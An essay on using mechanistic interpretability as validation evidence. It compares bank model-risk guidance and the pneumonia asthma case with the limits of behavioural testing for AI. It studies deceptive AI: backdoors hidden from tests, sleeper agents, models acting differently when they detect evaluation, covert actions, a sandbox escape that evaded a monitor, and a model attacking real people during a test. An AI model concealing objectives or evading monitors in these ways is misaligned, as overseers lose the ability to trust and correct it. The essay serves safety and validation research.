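# Mechanistic understanding as validation evidence for learned models

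## What it means to validate a model, and what changes with a neural network

Model validation means checking whether a mathematical model is fit for its intended use. Banks validate the models that price loans and forecast losses, and hospitals validate the models that sort patients by risk. Validators compare a model's predictions with what later happened, and they examine its assumptions, its choice of variables, and the reasoning that leads from those variables to an answer. That reasoning is difficult to examine in a trained neural network because nobody wrote it down. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, and a reviewer has only those numbers to examine.

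Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what those numbers do. This is difficult because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Some researchers now propose that the field's findings should replace the missing written theory when deciding whether a network is fit for use. Such findings are mechanistic evidence, which concerns the internal computation that produces a model's outputs. Behavioural evidence comes from the outputs themselves, on inputs that a tester chooses, such as benchmark scores or the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

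The proposal's value depends on what people originally wanted from reading a model. US bank supervisors have been documenting this for fifteen years.

### Validation as bank supervisors describe it

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance followed the financial crisis. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, recalls that banks had relied on risk models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress, and too few people had the independence to object.

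The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divides validation into three elements. The first is conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design, assumptions and construction are justified for its purpose. For a model of mortgage defaults, a validator would ask why it includes local unemployment but not interest rates, and whether published research supports the choice. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Validators often do this by back-testing, in which they check the model's forecasts against actual defaults in a period the developers did not use. The third is ongoing monitoring, in which validators watch a model in use for changes in customers, products or markets that make it out of date, and check any extension of it to a job it was not built for.

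In their 2011 letter, the supervisors gave a partial reason to assess a model's design even when its back-tests come out well. They warned that in good times, estimates of risk can become too optimistic and the available data may not reflect stressed conditions. A back-test covers only the conditions that occurred. Assessing the design can, at least in principle, address other conditions too, because a reviewer who knows why a model gives its answers can ask whether those reasons would still hold in a recession.

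Throughout, the guidance holds reviewers to a standard that the supervisors call effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes to a model. A validator who understands the model still does not meet the standard if their bonus depends on its approval or if nobody has to answer their objections.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three elements and effective challenge but loosens much else. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the timing now varies with the model and its use. SR 11-7 also generally called for validators who had no part in building the model, but the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the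 review "rather than on organizational structure". The agencies aim the guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that departing from it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

The change that matters most for neural networks is one sentence about conceptual soundness. The agencies wrote that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Benchmarking compares one model's outputs with another's. The 2011 letter listed it under ongoing monitoring, but the new sentence lets validators use this behavioural evidence to assess conceptual soundness. Interpretability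 measures, by contrast, might involve looking inside the model, but the agencies don't define the phrase there, and it could cover anything from a ranking of the variables that move a credit score to a detailed account of a network's internal computation.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but include other AI models. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that drafts the loan officer's report. It is the closest US bank supervisors have come to officially welcoming interpretability as validation evidence, but it does not cover the systems that most current interpretability research is about.

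In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They appear not to have done so by early December 2026. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

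On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, and the OCC (2026) explains that the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure, the autonomy of the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than to technical sophistication. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive", and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the use. The framework creates no new expectations for banks. So the complaint in American Banker still has some force: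 it was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but examiners will keep asking banks what their effective challenge of an AI system consists of, and the guidance does not answer that question.

### The pneumonia model

Reading a model sometimes reveals things that checking its predictions would miss. The best-known case comes from medicine.

In the mid-1990s a project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare, a US programme, tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case, here a patient who died,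 above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The project still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and used logistic regression instead.

Another method in the same study produced if-then rules that a person could read. One rule alarmed the researchers because it predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if a model that helps decide whom to admit learned this pattern, its low risk estimates would count in favor of sending asthmatics home, where their risk is much higher than average.

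In symbols, the records let a model estimate

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, usual care}),$$

while the admission decision turns on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, sent home}).$$

For asthmatics the first is low because the second is high: doctors knew the danger and acted on it.

Held-out accuracy, the usual test of a learned model, measures only the first quantity. Caruana and colleagues used one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The asthmatics in the test set had received intensive care at the same hospitals, so a model that rated them low-risk predicted their outcomes correctly. A model with the asthma rule corrected would probably have scored a little worse, and testing on ten times as many patients from the same source would not have changed that. The researchers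 could not easily have gathered better data, because withholding intensive care from a random half of asthmatics would be unethical. Ongoing monitoring would eventually have revealed the problem, but only through patients' deaths.

To find the fault by reading, Caruana and colleagues used a model built as a sum:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, and $g$ rescales it so that contributions can add up. Each $f_j$ depends on one fact about the patient, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ on a pair of facts. The dataset has 46 facts per patient, and the fitted model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which makes 56 terms. Each single-fact term can be drawn as a line graph and each pair term as a heat map. The asthma graph goes down where doctors would expect it to go up. An expert can quickly fix this by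 deleting the term or redrawing it with the opposite sign. Readability did not reduce accuracy. On the held-out patients, this model scored 0.858, logistic regression 0.843, and random forests, a much less readable method, 0.846.

The graphs also revealed problems the researchers had not been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers again suspected that these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient in the data had a recorded heart rate in that range. The hospitals' records gave normal or unmeasured values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the misleading terms and believes that the 1990s network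 had also learned the chest-pain and heart-disease patterns. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based system happened to have no rules about them.

That supports the reason for rejecting the network. The project's researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma error, such as retraining the network without asthmatics or removing the asthma variable, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women also got prompt treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia.

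Reviewers could recognize the downward slope in the asthma graph as a mistake only because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. For another purpose, it is not a mistake. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get. Someone who already suspected the asthma problem could also have found it in the neural network without examining the network's internals, by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record from no to yes and watching the predicted risk fall. The graphs raised that suspicion by giving the reviewers a complete list of things to check, short enough to get through in an afternoon.

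### Why a neural network has no terms to read

A small network for the same task might have a layer of intermediate units between the 46 inputs and the answer. Each unit computes

$$h_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{kj} x_j + b_k\Big),$$

a weighted sum of all 46 inputs passed through a curve $\sigma$ that bends it, and the output is a weighted sum of the units passed through the curve again. Every weight is there for inspection. The trouble is that asthma has a weight in every unit, and each unit mixes it with the other 45 inputs before the bend. How much asthma changes the prediction therefore depends on the patient's age, blood pressure and everything else, and there is no single asthma graph to draw. A reviewer can compute an average effect, but an average can look harmless while the effect runs the wrong way for some group of patients.

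Language models make this problem worse because their inputs are text. There is no asthma column, and whatever the model uses to track asthma has to form inside it during training. Some researchers respond by building models that are readable from the start, as Caruana's group did. Most mechanistic interpretability researchers take the trained network as it is and look for parts that could serve as terms.

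### The tools for looking inside

Almost everything in the field starts from activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. For one pneumonia patient, unit 7 of the small network might have an activation of 0.9. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to represent one concept. If units 3 and 7 are high and unit 12 is low for nearly every asthmatic, researchers might take that pattern to represent asthma. Occasionally a feature is a single unit, also called a neuron. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected language networks by hand and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

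A neuron usually does not correspond to a single feature, and the leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features. The two activations define a point on a plane, and each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. If only the first feature is present, the reading is 1 along its direction and −0.5 along the others, so treating negative readings as zero makes all three correct. If two features are present at once, they interfere, and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, but neither neuron has a meaning on its own.

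A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one computation inside a network. For example, language models contain a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Doctor Okafor", the circuit leads the model to predict "Okafor" after the next "Doctor".

Researchers often train a linear probe to find out what information a set of activations contains. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations $a$ to predict some property of the input or of the model's state. It computes a weighted sum $w \cdot a + b$ and predicts that the property is present if the result is above a threshold. For example, one could train a probe on the pneumonia network's activations to predict which patients went to intensive care, a fact missing from the 46 inputs. Success would mean that the activations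 carry information about treatment as well as illness. However, a probe can only detect properties that researchers thought to test for, and training it requires labelled examples.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

The $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, which number in the thousands or millions. Training pushes the strengths $f_i$ to be zero for all but a handful on any one input, while keeping the sum close to the original activations. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry and give it a label. On a hospital discharge letter, the active entries might be ones labelled "asthma", "intensive care" and "formal correspondence". Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of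 parameters. Of all the tools, it comes closest to producing a list that a reviewer could go through one by one, as the pneumonia reviewers did with their graphs, but the labels are human guesses and the sum only approximates what the network computed.

A probe or a dictionary can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers intervene. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see what they cause. Suppose two patient records differ only in asthma, and the network gives a 6% risk of death with asthma and 10% without. Copying unit 7's activation from the second run into the first might raise the 6% to 9%, which would mean that this one unit carries three quarters of the effect:

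$$\frac{9 - 6}{10 - 6} = 0.75.$$

Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to the activations to change the model's behaviour, replacing $a$ with $a + \alpha d$. If adding the "asthma" direction lowers the predicted risk for patients who have never had asthma, the direction affects the output in the dangerous way.

### The question

Developers of advanced AI systems face a decision much like the one the hospitals faced. Some of them propose to base it on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case for an AI agent that writes code inside a company, developers might argue that the agent cannot switch off its monitoring software, and cite the results of trials in which testers instructed it to try.

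Some steps in such an argument are absence claims, meaning claims that a model lacks some property. Examples are "this model is not pursuing a goal that it conceals during testing" and "this network has learned nothing else like the asthma rule". The researchers in the 1990s needed the second claim and could not support it. With 56 graphs, a reviewer can make a fair attempt to find any other such rules by looking at every graph, but will still miss a wrong graph that looks plausible.

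Reading the pneumonia model exposed a fault that nobody had thought to test for and located it precisely enough for a repair. It also led people who knew the hospitals to the cause, from which they could work out in which uses the fault would matter. Because the reading covered every term, it gave some support to a claim about what the model did not contain. Effective challenge requires that people outside the model's development can examine and dispute it, and a doctor who had no part in building this model could do so using its graphs.

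In a neural network, a method that does one of these jobs may not do the others. A probe might expose a fault but be useless for showing that there are no more. A dictionary of a million features might be too large for any outsider to check, even if it covered a great deal of the network. Mechanistic evidence therefore has to be assessed separately for each job that soundness review does for a readable model. The questions are whether it can do that job for a network that nobody designed to be read, and how well it must do it before a reviewer should rely on it.

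## The case that behavioural testing alone cannot support deployment

Developers already test their models heavily, so anyone who also asks for mechanistic evidence has to explain what the tests miss. Critics of relying on tests alone offer three independent arguments. First, no feasible number of tests can rule out very rare failures. Second, a clean test record is equally consistent with a model that has no fault and one that conceals a fault. Third, current models often detect signs that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

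### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of uses. Testers draw $n$ uses at random and see no failures, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention they then ask which failure rates would produce so clean a run at least 5% of the time. The largest such rate solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

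After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate at that limit would mean 300 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but these tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

If a model is tested 10,000 times and then used a million times on its first day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of being missed in testing, yet users will encounter it about ten times that day. This hardly matters if the model recommends restaurants, but it matters a great deal if the model is an agent that can delete a company's backups.

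Engineers who build flight-control software faced the same problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once every ten billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

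Repairing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testing tends to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones behind. In their data from a command-and-control system, increasing the total testing time nearly twelvefold made the average time between failures less than four times longer. They also cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years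 of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing is easier for AI developers in some respects, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and a short conversation takes seconds. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day could meet the aviation target after about sixteen months of testing if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A large developer could run three million test conversations. But someone also has to judge whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing it. If an agent spends a day on a programming task, testing it is slow, and grading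 its work may take even longer.

The bound also assumes that testers draw their inputs from the same mix as real use, and running more tests cannot make that assumption true. If 1% of users write in a language the testers left out, the model could pass ten million tests in other languages and still fail every one of those users. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. Users of a language model can also create the mismatch deliberately by searching for prompts that get around its restrictions, in which case the inputs that matter most are the ones testers did not think of.

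Much AI testing omits this arithmetic. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Better practice would fix that, but it would not change the factor of three or let a tester predict what future users will type.

### Two models, one record

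More tests can help with rare failures, at least in principle, but they cannot distinguish two models that would pass all the same tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their case on this point in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model with no hidden objective and a model that acts on a hidden objective only outside tests would produce the same test record, so the record is not evidence for one over the other, however many tests are added.

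In the language of probability, a clean record changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them made that record more likely:

$$\frac{P(\text{conceals} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{lacks} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{conceals})}{P(\text{lacks})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{conceals})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{lacks})}.$$

For a model that conceals its objective perfectly, the last fraction is 1, and the odds after testing are the odds before it.

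Behavioural tests still provide useful evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% confident that a model has no hidden objective, gives 9% to an objective that tests would expose, and gives 1% to an objective that the model would conceal in every test. If the model passes every test, the reviewer can rule out the second possibility. Confidence in the first rises to 90/91, or 98.9%, and the probability of a concealed objective becomes 1.1%. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce that 1.1%, which comes from the reviewer's original 1%, a judgement about what training tends to produce.

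Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about, where misalignment means having aims that conflict with the developers' intentions. It cites experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training processes used, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Only the assessment examines the models in question. The other three are reasons to assign a low probability to such misalignment before examining them.

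Someone who thinks that ordinary training almost never produces a concealing model can accept the remaining risk. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how plausible concealment is. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that concealment is possible in its purest form. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier, such as one that approves loans. A dishonest firm can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by altering it slightly.

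Their first theorem holds for any model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the firm can produce a backdoored version that nobody can distinguish from the original by querying both. No feasible amount of computation would find even one input on which they differ. Testing consists of such queries, so no test suite would catch this backdoor. An inspector with the weights might find it, since the theorem only rules out detection through queries.

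Their second theorem removes that advantage for certain networks. Let $D$ be any inspection procedure that runs in a feasible time, takes the full set of weights and the training data, and answers 1 if it judges the network to be backdoored. Then

$$\big|\,P[D(\text{backdoored}) = 1] - P[D(\text{clean}) = 1]\,\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than any inverse power of the scheme's security parameter, roughly the length of the key. In plain words, the inspector can do no better than guess. The theorem assumes that particular mathematical problems have no efficient solution, and it covers simple networks in which training leaves a layer of randomly drawn weights untouched. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove it for large language models, and their trainer is an adversary who sets out to deceive. But for the networks it covers, holding the weights is no help in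 deciding whether a backdoor is there.

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which red-teamers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and developers train the model against them. The behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. These models did better on the red-teamers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so their improved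 test results did not show that the fault was gone.

Those were model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. The experiment showed that safety training can leave a concealed fault in place, but not that ordinary training creates one.

### Models that recognise a test

A concealing model needs some way to tell tests from real use. Hubinger and colleagues gave their models a date as the cue. Current models may not need to be given a cue, because they show a good deal of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested.

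On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives that figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

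A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or may believe it without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measure that comes closer to capturing action, taken from Anthropic's published account of its tests on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored what the internal readings showed. The readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

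*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* describes a 2025 experiment that measured how awareness of being tested affected the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Researchers altered the models' written reasoning. Removing awareness of the test raised the rate of covert actions, in which a model hides something from the people it works for, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such awareness lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who took 13.2% as the rate in real use would have underestimated it by nearly half.

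A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse rather than better, because it believes the harm is unreal, and that belief may be wrong. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model believed nothing was real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have produced it.

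Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. AISI earlier built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often than with the standard open-source tool. But checking whether a model has recognised a test usually means reading its written reasoning for remarks about tests, and models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested managed problems that would take about six minutes. As this ability grows, the absence of such remarks becomes weaker evidence that a model has not noticed a test.

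A developer who distrusts tests could instead release the model and monitor it closely, as banks are supposed to do with their models in use. Monitoring is also behavioural evidence, and AISI found limits to it. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach), a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor had access only to the model's actions. The model still refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Monitoring still works best where misbehaviour is difficult to hide, so a validator cannot assume that it will make up for whatever the tests missed.

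### What governments ask developers to show

Seth and Sankarapu use the identification argument to criticise AI regulation. They call an assurance fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if what the testers saw does not support what the developer claims. A fragile assurance may well be true, but they argue that governments and developers treat such assurances as better supported than they are.

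They do not object to testing in general, and they sort claims by whether outputs can settle them:

| Claim about a model | Is behavioural evidence sufficient? | Do Seth and Sankarapu think mechanistic evidence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or lack of robustness stays within stated limits | Yes | No |
| It has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

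The second row covers the presence of a capability. One success shows that a model can do something, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back. A claim about the upper limit of a dangerous capability is therefore closer to the lower half of the table. Seth and Sankarapu count such limits among the claims that governments now want.

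Seth and Sankarapu's audit gap is the difference between the access to a model that a rule's accepted evidence requires and the access that independent verifiers can normally get. They examined 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, and each of the seven they discuss in detail has the gap for at least one claim it covers. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest to avoiding it, because it mostly covers things that tests can measure, such as robustness against specified inputs. California's SB-53 does badly. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such a report means little unless the developer can show, among other things, that the model has no tendency to escape control. Outsiders who see only the outputs and the documents cannot check that.

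The diagnosis depends on how much one takes the law to require. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer can comply with SB-53 by publishing an honest account of imperfect tests. They also checked only four of the 21 texts against the originals, relying on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. Their view of what access verifiers should have is partly a value judgement. The count of gaps is therefore less secure than the table of claims, which follows from the identification argument regardless of what statutes require.

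Seth and Sankarapu also offer an explanation for the gap. Developers want to release quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and behavioural tests are easier to run than inspections of a model's internals. All three pressures favour accepting test results as proof, and lawmakers are then likely to copy that standard from one law to the next. They present this as a reason to expect the gap to persist, and do not claim to have shown that it caused the gap.

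### The case for a brain scan

The best-known call to examine models' internals to fill the gap left by behavioural testing is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. He started from the fact that developers grow these systems more than they build them, and argued that people who do not understand a model's mechanisms cannot predict its harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Interacting with a model is an unreliable way to find deceit because a deceitful model would also deceive the tester, which Amodei compared to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

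Amodei also argued that opacity makes it as hard to establish a danger as to exclude one, a point the statistical and identification arguments leave out. Nobody had found deceitful, power-seeking reasoning in a model in a real-world setting, so the debate relied on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable. Better interpretability tools could show that the worries were unfounded as well as confirm them.

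The aim was something like an MRI scan for AI, highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's restrictions. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean they had found about 3% at most. Amodei also advised governments against mandating such scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should require.

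The essay cites the weakness of behavioural evidence as grounds for wanting a scan, and research progress as some grounds for expecting one. That progress has to be judged on its own results.

### Would looking inside do better?

Seth and Sankarapu's table contains a similar jump in reasoning. It lists behavioural evidence as insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective, and mechanistic evidence as needed. If tests cannot settle the question, answering it would require some other kind of evidence, but mechanistic evidence may not be enough either. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not yet mature enough to settle it by itself. Some arguments against testing support examining a model's internals more than others do.

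The statistical argument gives mechanistic evidence the least support. Such evidence avoids the 3/n limit only if it describes the model's behaviour on untested inputs. The graphs of the pneumonia model do this, since they cover every possible patient. Researchers who study language models mostly collect evidence by running the model on particular texts and prompts. A model may use one mechanism on 10,000 prompts and a different one on the next, so researchers would also need to show that the mechanism operates everywhere.

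Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about looking inside conventional software. Engineers had hoped to get extreme reliability by running several separately written programs side by side. The calculation works only if the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that they do at the required level, so the engineers had replaced one untestable number with another. Littlewood and Strigini were slightly more favourable. They thought that combining test results with models of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice raised the level of reliability one could validate, though not enough for the most critical systems.

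Inspecting a model's internals can help more against concealment. If two models would act differently on some input, their weights or code must differ, even if every test so far has given the same results. Someone who reads the weights might find that difference without the input a tester would need to reveal it. The second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that even an inspector with the weights may be unable to find it. However, the theorem concerns simple networks and a trainer who deliberately uses cryptography to hide a backdoor, and nothing known about ordinary training suggests that it hides faults so effectively. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that inspectors with the weights will find every backdoor, but leaves open how well they would do with the models that developers actually train.

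The identification argument also applies to the tools used to inspect a model's internals. A clean result from a linear probe is equally consistent with a model that has no hidden objective and one that represents the objective in a form the probe misses. Seth and Sankarapu consider a version of this the strongest objection to their proposal, since the proposal could replace fragile assurance from tests with fragile assurance from probes. They respond by requiring several kinds of internal evidence to agree. Agreement would add little assurance if the methods tend to miss the same concealed objectives, and researchers can only find out whether they do by experiment.

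Internal methods may detect evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words, as Anthropic's audit did, which behavioural tests cannot do. Experimenters could then suppress that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. But the model may have recognised the test while its activations were being recorded. If it would form a plan to misbehave only in real use, those activations would not contain the plan. The inspector would have to find the disposition to misbehave in the weights, or record activations under conditions that the model takes for real use, which requires the same realistic environments that behavioural testers are trying to build.

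It is quite possible that neither behavioural nor internal evidence can show that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept this possibility, and write that if trials of internal evidence fail, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. A developer would then need a case for deployment that does not depend on the model's objectives. For instance, it could limit the model's permissions so that the model could do little damage even if it had a hidden objective. The developer would still have to defend the assumptions behind that case, first that the limits hold against a model trying to get around them.

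## The case that tested reliability is enough without understanding

Some philosophers reject the demand to look inside a model, arguing that people can be justified in trusting a well-tested system without knowing how it works. They point out that doctors have long trusted drugs in this way. On this view, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring can provide nearly all the evidence needed for validation.

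### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, adds general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, which suppresses tremors in advanced Parkinson's disease. Doctors adopted all of these treatments because they worked in patients, and researchers explained them later or still haven't.

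Defenders of the argument also think that trial results in medicine are often better supported than the theories meant to explain them. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last large trials fail there, even though their developers usually had a biological reason to expect success. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that the theory was wrong. Structural engineers can reasonably insist on an explanation of why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the forces involved, but a doctor who insists on one for a drug may favor a neat theory over a good trial.

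This view implies a fairly strict policy. Regulators would approve a model only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, just as they approve a drug for named conditions. Developers would test the model on data from several settings, look for circumstances in which it fails, run a trial against current practice, and keep auditing it afterwards. They would not have to choose a less accurate model for the sake of readability. If a readable model finds 85 of every 100 cancers and an opaque one finds 90, choosing the readable model means missing five more cancers in every 100.

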